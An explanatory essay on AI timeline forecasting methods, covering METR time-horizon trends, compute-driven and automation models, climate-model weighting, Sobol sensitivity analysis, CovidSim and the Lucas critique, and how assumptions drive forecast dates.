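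The two steepest curves failed first. Both predicted an 80% horizon of 250 hours by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about an hour, so it would have had to double eight times in about four months.

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this strong evidence against the graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 that November was about 42 minutes. But the graph didn't come from the forecasting model, so its error is only indirect evidence against the model.

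METR's seven-month doubling trend has looked too slow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the newer data and estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

The estimated doubling time also changes little when researchers analyze the human data differently. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody finished, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the doubling time could be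 wrong too. This remains untested because METR hasn't released the data.

The new normal, a steady exponential at the newer pace, fits best so far, but its dates now look too early. Eight doublings of 4.3 months, starting from one hour in February 2026, reach 250 hours around the end of 2028. Reaching 20,000 hours takes until about spring 2031. Those dates are closest to the quadexp's, so the later data support the new normal's shape but the quadexp's dates.

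The "last gasp" model, in which growth levels off at a ceiling, still fits the data. If the ceiling were ten hours, an AI with a one-hour horizon would be only about 10% below the exponential trend. Horizons have since become harder to measure, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until May 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on work that needs judgement. Anyone who still expects a ceiling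 can fit the new points too by assuming a higher one.

The reanalysis that gave the 4.3-month figure shows how little the data constrain the shape of the growth curve. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. The reanalysis fits four curves for ability over time: a straight line (which gives an exponential horizon), an accelerating quadratic, a flexible power law, and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. The table gives average dates for 50% horizons, leaving out the curve with a ceiling because it almost never reaches them.

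| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The analyst also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on an unknown date. Bayesian methods start with a prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and then use the data to narrow it. Here the data hardly changed the range of dates, so the estimate of when the horizon would become infinite came almost entirely from the analyst's assumptions.

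The level of the 80% horizon is also uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only five minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks lower the average. METR's estimate is 42 minutes. In the exponential version, switching from typical to random tasks moves the one-month date from February 2029 to October 2030. A statistician who works with METR replied that noise in METR's estimated task times probably exaggerates the gap, and that his own model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

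### A ruler that may bend

Measuring AI ability in human time is part of the problem. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line did.

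The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's graph.

Forecasters care about the part of the curve that nobody has measured. Suppose AI ability grows steadily. If difficulty levels off again for tasks of several weeks, the horizon will rise sharply and look superexponential. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon will grow more slowly, even though AI is improving as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the straight line. The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours.

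Cotra gives a reason to expect flattening. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but they can usually divide up a project that would take one person a month. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI agents that reliably handle 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size by passing pieces to one another. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. The argument is plausible, but the measured time horizons neither support nor undermine it, because it is about how projects are organised.

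### Compute, algorithms and the calendar

People who agree on the curve can still disagree about its cause. Since 2019, the time horizon, the computation that companies use and the efficiency of algorithms have all grown roughly exponentially. Each is nearly a straight line against time on a logarithmic scale, so any one of them can be fitted to predict any other.

Suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while computation has grown fourfold a year. One forecaster could assume that the horizon grows 3.3-fold every year, and another that it grows as computation to the power 0.86, since 4^0.86 is 3.3. Both models fit the past data equally well. If growth in computation then falls to twofold a year, the first model still forecasts a doubling every seven months, while the second forecasts a doubling every 14 months.

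Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if computation is the driver. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the computation in a training run, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computation spent on experiments. The top equation assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute. The other is a standard economic model of research, in which ideas get harder to find as A rises (β here is unrelated to the β in the epidemic model). Its only research input is experimental computation, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. They acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute and that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

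They also assume that experiments and training take constant shares of a company's research computation. With steady growth, the efficiency of algorithms then settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of experimental computation. Because the horizon and computation both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

growth in horizon = c × growth in research computation

where c is a constant. Halving the growth in computation halves the growth in the horizon.

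Whitfill and colleagues then looked for data that could separate the causes. Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, language models share algorithms but differ in training computation, so comparing them keeps A fixed while C varies. Across about four orders of magnitude of computation, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. Ten times the computation gave nearly three times the horizon. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also tests only the link between computation and ability, not whether researchers matter.

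The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. One-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period. For instance, if growth halved at the start of 2029, a milestone due at the start of 2030 on the old trend would be one year late, and a milestone due at the start of 2033 would be four years late.

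They relaxed some of the assumptions. When they assumed that each extra unit of computation brings smaller gains, as their data weakly suggest, the delays got longer, and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. When they added human researchers, halving the growth in computation cut growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they didn't include a fast-growing supply of AI researchers, which is the case that matters most to takeoff models.

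There is now some evidence that AI labour contributes to research progress, which counts against treating computation as the only research input. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but outsiders cannot easily check how much each cause contributed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

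The same difficulty in separating causes makes it hard to estimate how much algorithms contribute. Whitfill and colleagues use their theory and METR's data to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which is close to earlier estimates, but their 95% range runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Two models that agree

When the data fit several models, readers may be tempted to look for a result on which those models agree. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026), Thomas Kwa presents a small model for comparison with the AI Futures Model. His model has eight parameters, and he counts 33 in the AI Futures Model.

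| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Time horizons | Used, and may grow superexponentially | Not used |
| Automation of coding tasks | An S-curve with a ceiling of 105%, so it can pass 100% | An S-curve that never reaches 100% |
| Research taste | Modelled separately | Left out |
| Median result in early 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | Over 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 |

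The smaller model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E½))

S is software efficiency, C is computation, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because people do only the tasks that AI can't, so each remaining task gets more human attention as f rises. σ is the S-curve, E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute. The other letters are constants.

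A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the middle of his ranges, getting from there to 99% takes a 6.3 order-of-magnitude increase in effective compute. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude a year combined, so the increase takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full simulation gives a later date, presumably because new ideas get harder to find and growth in computation slows after 2029.

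Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The small model gets to near-full automation in the early 2030s without using time horizons at all, which is useful to know because the AI Futures Model's dates might have depended on superexponential time horizons. Kwa had worried about this because changing the parameter for superexponential growth could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He would rather rely on direct measurements of uplift.

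However, the agreement is weaker evidence for the date than it would be if the two models had been built separately. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and set its parameters by educated guesses, drawing on other timeline models and on asking around. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in its progress report for that month. Both models assume that automation follows an S-curve in effective compute and that automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute. An error in either assumption would therefore make both models wrong.

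Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's model and Whitfill and colleagues' model both assume that growth in computation slows around 2030. Kwa's still reaches 99% automation by about 2032, because automated research makes up for much of the loss. Nothing makes up for it in the other model, where even the ability to do one-month tasks can be delayed by years. The main difference is whether AI labour counts as a research input. Kwa doubts that a hindcast could test this, since AI labour barely existed before 2025.

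### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have had to consider how independent their models are because they routinely average dozens of them from research centres around the world. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate Model Genealogy*, compared the models' simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall and arranged them in a family tree. Most models closely resembled their own predecessors, and some resembled models from other centres with which they shared code or ideas. Twenty models may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent estimates, and a simple average gives the most weight to the family with the most members.

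Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to correct for this in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence*. The weight w of model i is proportional to

wᵢ = e^(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ e^(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, so models that match the record badly lose weight. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model i and another model j. If two models are exact copies, S is zero and the denominator is 2 for each, so together they count as one model. Researchers have to choose the two σ terms, which set how quickly weight falls with distance.

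The top half of the fraction became important with the models that research centres prepared for the 2021 report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Some of them warmed by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubled, above the 2–5°C range that the IPCC considered very likely from several lines of evidence. In 2022 Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that taking a plain average of the new models would overstate future warming. The IPCC had avoided a plain average for its own temperature projections.

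Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied weights of this kind to 33 of the new models. In a scenario with very high emissions, the weights lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, relative to 1995–2014. The average fell because models that overstated recent warming also tended to project more warming later, so the past record was some guide to the future.

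Forecasters could use both parts of the formula, independence and performance, and some already narrow a set of simulated futures when a new measurement arrives. Weighting by independence would make Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model share much of their weight. Weighting by performance would have nearly eliminated titotal's two steepest curves by mid-2026. But it would have given the superexponential and quadexp fits almost equal weights because both match the same eleven points, even though one reaches infinity while the other is at four months. Adding more curves of either kind would change the average without adding evidence about which is right.

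## Finding the assumptions that drive the result

A parameter that can't be estimated well from data does little harm if the forecast barely depends on it. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each uncertain assumption, so forecasters can use it to decide which estimates need more research.

### One at a time, then all together

The simplest version changes one assumption and keeps the rest at their central values. Most timeline models come down to one division, with T for the years to the milestone, G for the gap in orders of magnitude and g for the yearly gain:

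T = G ÷ g

Suppose a forecaster puts the gap G at 12 and the growth rate g at 1, which makes T 12 years, but is unsure of both. The standard deviation is 0.2 for ln G and 0.35 for ln g, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, for G and e^0.35, or 1.42, for g.

| Change | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Gap one standard deviation larger | 14.7 |
| Gap one standard deviation smaller | 9.8 |
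| Growth one standard deviation faster | 8.5 |
| Growth one standard deviation slower | 17.0 |

The growth rate matters more, but the table doesn't show how uncertain the date is, because both numbers could be wrong at once. To find that out, forecasters draw every assumption at random from its range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The method is called Monte Carlo simulation. This example is simple enough to do on paper. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, ln T = ln G − ln g, and if G and g are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

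Var(ln T) = 0.2² + 0.35² = 0.04 + 0.1225 = 0.1625

The variance of ln T is 0.1625, so its standard deviation is 0.40, which gives an 80% range of about 7 to 20 years. The growth rate contributes 0.1225 of that variance, or 75%, and the gap contributes the other 25%.

Most models are too complicated for this shortcut. For those, analysts often use the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

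Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the output and Xᵢ is one of the assumptions. The analyst fixes Xᵢ at some value, lets everything else vary, and averages the results to get E[Y | Xᵢ], then repeats this for many values of Xᵢ. If the averages differ a lot, Xᵢ matters a lot. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. In the example, the index for the growth rate is 0.75 when Y is ln T.

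An assumption can also affect the result in combination with others, and the total Sobol index includes those effects. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every other assumption. For ln T, the first-order and total indices are equal because the logarithms add. For T in years, the first-order indices are 0.74 for the growth rate and 0.23 for the gap. The remaining 3% of the variance comes from their interaction, because slow growth adds more years when the gap is large.

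If the forecaster enters the growth rate as exactly 1, with no range, the standard deviation of ln T falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the 80% range narrows to about 9 to 15 years. The forecast looks twice as certain, although the forecaster has no new evidence. A sensitivity analysis won't reveal the mistake, because an input that never varies gets an index of zero.

The indices also depend on how wide a range the forecaster chooses. If the standard deviation for the growth rate were 0.1 instead of 0.35, the growth rate's share of the variance would drop from 75% to 20%, even with the same equation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the website for Davidson's takeoff model, partly addresses this by showing two sets of simulations, one with 10,000 draws from the standard ranges and one with a more aggressive range for the computation needed to automate every task. The site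 also ranks the parameters by importance, in an analysis it calls superficial.

### Nineteen parameters out of 940

The method has been applied to CovidSim, the large epidemic simulation behind the Imperial College projections. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) counted 940 input parameters. Many of these, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in simulating COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in exploratory rounds and gave each an even spread of plausible values. Their algorithm concentrated its runs on the parameters that affected the results. These rounds narrowed the 60 parameters to 19, which the researchers varied together in 3,000 runs for each of two lockdown scenarios.

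Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variance in total deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. These were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing reduced contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves. The 19 first-order indices added up to a little under 80% of the variance in one scenario and roughly 90% in the other, and combinations of parameters accounted for the rest.

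Edeling and colleagues also measured how much the simulation amplified its input uncertainty. They divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, averaged the results separately for inputs and outputs, and compared the two averages. The outputs were three times as uncertain as the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice as uncertain in the looser one. The ratio is about 1.5 in the division example above.

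The amplification raised the central forecast as well as widening the spread. For the stricter scenario, Imperial had published a forecast of 8,700 deaths, and the current version of the code gives 9,500 with its standard settings. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that 9,500, and there was a small chance of a toll five or six times Imperial's. A single run with a best guess for every input can therefore be well below the average of all the plausible runs.

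Even so, the wide ranges did not capture what happened. Britain recorded far more deaths than the stricter scenario allowed for, and the looser scenario fitted better but still badly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the epidemic must have started earlier than the simulation assumed. They had fixed the reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start) and the rules for triggering lockdowns within each scenario. The Imperial team had not claimed to predict the death toll, and its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once. But anyone who took the 95% range as a forecast of the real outcome would have been badly misled.

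### Growth rates without ranges

Biological Anchors has the same weakness as the forecast with a fixed growth rate. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the threshold over anchors 13 orders of magnitude apart, but she entered single values for the halving times of algorithms and the price of computation. Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that this made the model overconfident. He wanted these variables to have distributions that could change over time.

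The estimate of algorithmic progress later turned out to be the largest error in the inputs to Cotra's model, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Cotra did discuss which parameters mattered most, and she gave readers a tool for changing them. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses, though his main example was the falling price of computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and widened the forecast to include earlier dates.

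That is probably right about identifying the parameter, but it is less clear that the range would have been wide enough. Cotra's report cited evidence of halving times between 13 and 36 months across several kinds of computing task. The table keeps her long-run growth rates for price and spending, changes only the halving time for algorithms, and applies the result to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, starting in 2020.

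| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | Where it comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Slow end of the evidence she cited | 2052 |
| 30 months | Roughly her own assumption | 2051 |
| 16 months | The image-recognition study she relied on | 2044 |
| 13 months | Fast end of the evidence she cited | 2042 |
| 7.6 months | Threefold progress a year, the later estimate | 2036 |

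Varying this number over the range supported by the evidence in 2020 moves the date by ten years, so a careful analysis would have shown Cotra that algorithms needed more work. It would not have given her the later estimate, which lies outside that range.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach gives probability distributions for the four fitted constants in its scaling law (A, B, α and β) and for k, the amount of text a judge must read. The distribution for k is centred on about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the average scientific paper. With that value, the scaling law gives about 10³⁴ FLOP before any adjustment, compared with 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if k is the length of one average paper. The next table starts from 10³⁴ FLOP and changes one of these five numbers at a time by one standard deviation.

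| Parameter | Central value | One standard deviation | Change in the computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 21,000 tokens | A factor of 6.3 | 5.2 orders of magnitude either way |
| β | 0.28 | 0.05 | 2.8 down or 4.0 up |
| α | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.9 down or 2.6 up |
| A | 306 | 25 | 0.1 either way |
| B | 411 | 25 | 0.1 either way |

Squaring the average movement in each row and dividing each square by their total gives approximate first-order indices of a little over 60% for k, about a quarter for β, a little over a tenth for α, and near zero for A and B. The table leaves out the factor for slow human judges. That factor and k enter the formula only as a ratio, so a tenfold error in either has the same size of effect.

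Better experiments could give more precise estimates of α and β, which describe how prediction error falls as training runs grow. Such experiments wouldn't help estimate k, the forecasters' judgement of how long a text an AI must write convincingly before it can transform the economy. Without a sensitivity analysis, a reader might assume that a forecast built on a measured scaling law mostly reflects the measurements.

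The original AI 2027 timelines model drew the length of the first doubling from a range, but every superexponential run used the same 10% shortening per doubling. The revision later in 2025 drew the shortening from a range as well. The table uses the superexponential formula with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and leaves out any speedup from AI research.

| Shortening per doubling | Months to 250 hours (Jurkovic's threshold) | Months to 20,000 hours (Lifland's threshold) |
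|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

Increasing the shortening from 5% to 20% brings Lifland's date forward by more than two years. Lifland's own estimates of it had run from 7% to 30%, so a wide range was easy to justify.

The same model also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, which titotal criticised because METR's measurements have wide error bars. Leaving out that uncertainty matters much less, because halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, or about five months at most, to the forecast.

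### The AI Futures Model's most influential parameter

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its authors published a sensitivity analysis of them. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced the model, they explain that the five main sliders on its website control the parameters with the most impact. According to Kwa's notes on the analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depends most on the current doubling time of the time horizon, how much easier each successive doubling gets, and the horizon that the milestone requires. The time from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task, depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

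Several people have removed the assumption that doublings get easier, so that the time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. They got very different dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, and one reader who changed the setting on the website got 2042. Both results fall within the two-decade spread that had worried Kwa. METR notes that there is little data to estimate the parameter.

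Much of the disagreement probably comes from the other settings, which differ between users. In the previous table, for example, raising the threshold from 250 to 20,000 hours delays the milestone by eight months with a 10% shortening, but by 28 months with no shortening. Giving up the superexponential curve therefore delays the forecast far more for someone who believes in a high threshold. The total Sobol index includes this kind of combined effect, but the first-order index leaves it out.

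One of the model's builders found the same effect while answering a question from Kwa. Kwa had noticed that removing most of the superexponential growth also lengthened the later takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four, and asked why a parameter for the coding phase should affect the takeoff. The builder tried several ways of delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040.

| Settings changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
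|---|---|---|
| Each doubling only 1% easier than the last | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Highest threshold, each doubling 5% easier | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with a current doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

Raising the threshold alone could not push the date back that far. The takeoff took about four years in every row, which suggests that the parameter lengthened it mostly by delaying its start until computing power was growing more slowly in the model. Changing one number and watching the output would have suggested a direct link between the time-horizon trend and the speed of takeoff, but there seems to be little or none.

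The parameters also aren't independent, so changing one while leaving the others alone can produce a combination that nobody believes. Kokotajlo's 2034 date keeps everything else in his forecast unchanged. But someone who thinks the trend is a plain exponential might also think the recent, faster pace is the true one, and with a four-month doubling time even the exponential version gives 2030. Kokotajlo also doubted whether he should keep the same threshold, since a horizon of a given length would mean something different on an exponential trend. Sobol's division of the variance also assumes independent inputs, whereas the AI Futures Model links the parameters for coding ability to those for research taste by design.

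Even so, this sensitivity was one reason the AI Futures Project changed its model in mid-2026 to use coding uplift and revenue. The project also expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially, but the forecast date depends much less on that assumption.

Kwa tested his eight-parameter model by fixing one parameter at a time, drawing the others from their ranges, and plotting the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. The plot is close to the E[Y | Xᵢ] in Sobol's formula, but uses a median instead of a mean. The parameters that mattered most were how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share of research. The split between labour and computation mattered little, because both are growing fast.

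METR reports that strongly diminishing returns alone give dates around 2034, and that slow automation alone gives a date as late as 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 needs both.

A rough calculation, assuming steady growth in effective compute, shows how much each assumption changes the date. If that step from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold gain, the fast end of Kwa's range, 99% automation arrives around the start of 2029. If the step takes a 67-fold gain, the slow end, 99% automation arrives in mid-2034. Lowering the assumed share of research tasks that AI could do in January 2026 from 50% to 25% only moves the date from early 2031 to spring 2032.

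Kwa gives no range for the growth in software efficiency, which he sets at fivefold a year at the start of 2026, so his analysis can't rank it against the other inputs. Yet he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties in timelines. With threefold growth, the same rough calculation moves the central date from autumn 2031 to early 2033. He does vary how quickly progress gets harder, which covers part of the uncertainty. Still, it is a little surprising that he fixes the same quantity that Biological Anchors fixed six years earlier.

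### Missing mechanisms

A sensitivity analysis can only vary what is in the model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 model of the risk from out-of-control AI multiplies the probabilities of six events, all of which must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Anyone can try other values for the six probabilities, but the product doesn't depend on when the events happen or what else might happen first.

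A modeller with a background in health economics rebuilt a model of AI catastrophe risk as a race between three outcomes: out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, researchers find a reliable way to keep AI under control, or an unrelated disaster comes first. Each step takes an uncertain amount of time. The modeller ran the race thousands of times with estimates from a survey of people who work on AI risk. The change in structure lowered the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third.

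The 6.7% is not a reliable estimate, because the rebuilt model assumes that researchers solve the control problem completely and in one step, and the modeller admits that some survey questions were ambiguous. The size of the change matters more than the estimate itself, because someone could have spent years refining the six probabilities without discovering that the timing mattered this much.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that multiplying the steps also makes catastrophe look like an outcome that few paths lead to. He would instead list the things that must go right to avoid it. With six steps at a probability of 80% each, the probability of catastrophe is 26% if all six must go wrong to cause it, and 74% if all six must go right to avoid it. Again, varying the 80% would not show which structure to use.

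With Lifland's median parameters, the AI 2027 model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model puts it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Smaller speedup from AI research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
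| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research, along with labour | 1 year |

Forecasters could have found the first and third rows by varying numbers in the old model. The fourth row comes from a missing mechanism, since the old model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Part of the two-year row also comes from a missing mechanism. The old model didn't properly account for ideas getting harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Its authors, who write that they "didn't realize this implicit assumption", had in effect fixed the value of a parameter they didn't know existed.

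More such assumptions have turned up since. Until its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Model left out the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and colleagues add in a footnote that "there might be similar things we haven't thought of yet."

Forecasters account for this by adjusting the model's output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year. In the 2026 update their colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, to allow for delays that a simplified model might miss.

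The adjustments are guesses, but they are better than treating the model's range as complete. Lifland had also made the AI 2027 model's date later by hand, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Halstead's correction has to work in both directions, because the model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would shorten long takeoffs. He therefore put a random upper limit on their length as well.

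## Whether a trend holds when its causes change

Lifland and Halstead adjust their model's output because the model may leave out something that already matters. A forecast can also go wrong when a modeller measures a trend correctly but its causes later change. Economists have argued about this problem since Robert Lucas published the Lucas critique in 1976.

Governments at the time used large statistical models to choose their policies. Modellers estimated equations from past data and used them to calculate what a different policy would do. Lucas objected that the equations described how people had behaved under the old policy, and that people would behave differently under a new one. The best-known case is the link between inflation and unemployment. In simplified form, with every figure in per cent:

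inflation = expected inflation + 5 − unemployment

When people expect 2% inflation, 3% unemployment goes with 4% inflation. A government that sees this pattern in the record might accept 4% inflation to keep unemployment at 3%. But workers and firms soon come to expect 4% and build it into wages and prices, and then 3% unemployment goes with 6% inflation. The old pattern was real, but it depended on people's expectations, and the policy changed them.

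Lucas wanted equations based on things a policy doesn't change, such as how much people value spending now over spending later. Economists then built models in which households and firms make the best choices they can, given what they expect. By the 2000s, many central banks used these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models.

### Better foundations, similar forecasts

In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested one of the best-known of these models, built by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters. They gave it only the data available at each past date, then compared its forecasts with those from a statistical model and from the Federal Reserve's staff. The structural model did about as well as the other two, but all three forecast inflation and growth very poorly.

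Edge and Gürkaynak pointed out that a correct model might do just as badly. A good central bank offsets any rise in inflation it can foresee, so only unforeseeable changes remain. Since a wrong model would also forecast badly, they concluded that forecasting accuracy in those calm years was a poor test of a model's validity.

In 2013 Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi found no single best forecasting method. Simple statistical models usually predicted economic growth better at short horizons and the structural model did better at long ones, while for inflation it was the other way round. In 2015 Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide showed that a structural model with a financial sector, given data from late 2008, predicted a sharp recession and only a modest fall in inflation, which is what happened. Economists had published the parts of that model before the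 crisis, but they did not know which parts to choose until afterwards.

The statisticians Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi tested the Smets and Wouters model by swapping its data series at random, so that it might receive hours worked in place of inflation. The fit was often only slightly worse, and in a large share of cases it improved. A model whose equations describe how an economy works should fit the swapped data much worse.

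Even parameters that were supposed to stay fixed may change. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez found in 2007 that the parameters describing how often American firms change their prices had drifted along with inflation.

A timeline model with a better-justified structure won't necessarily forecast better. It could correctly describe how AI research works and still predict no better than a straight line through METR's time horizons. The reason to build one is that a straight line can't be used to answer some questions, such as what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

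### What kept the AI trends going

The time-horizon trend also comes from a period when AI companies spent more on computation every year and hired more researchers, while chip makers kept improving their products. If any of this changes, the trend may change too.

Neither spending on AI training nor AI companies' revenue can keep growing at its recent pace for long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest will cost about $120 billion in five years and $14 trillion in ten. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion by the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. The project lists chip production, investment, recruitment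 and energy as limits that could slow the time-horizon trend, and the delays that Whitfill and colleagues projected come from one of these limits.

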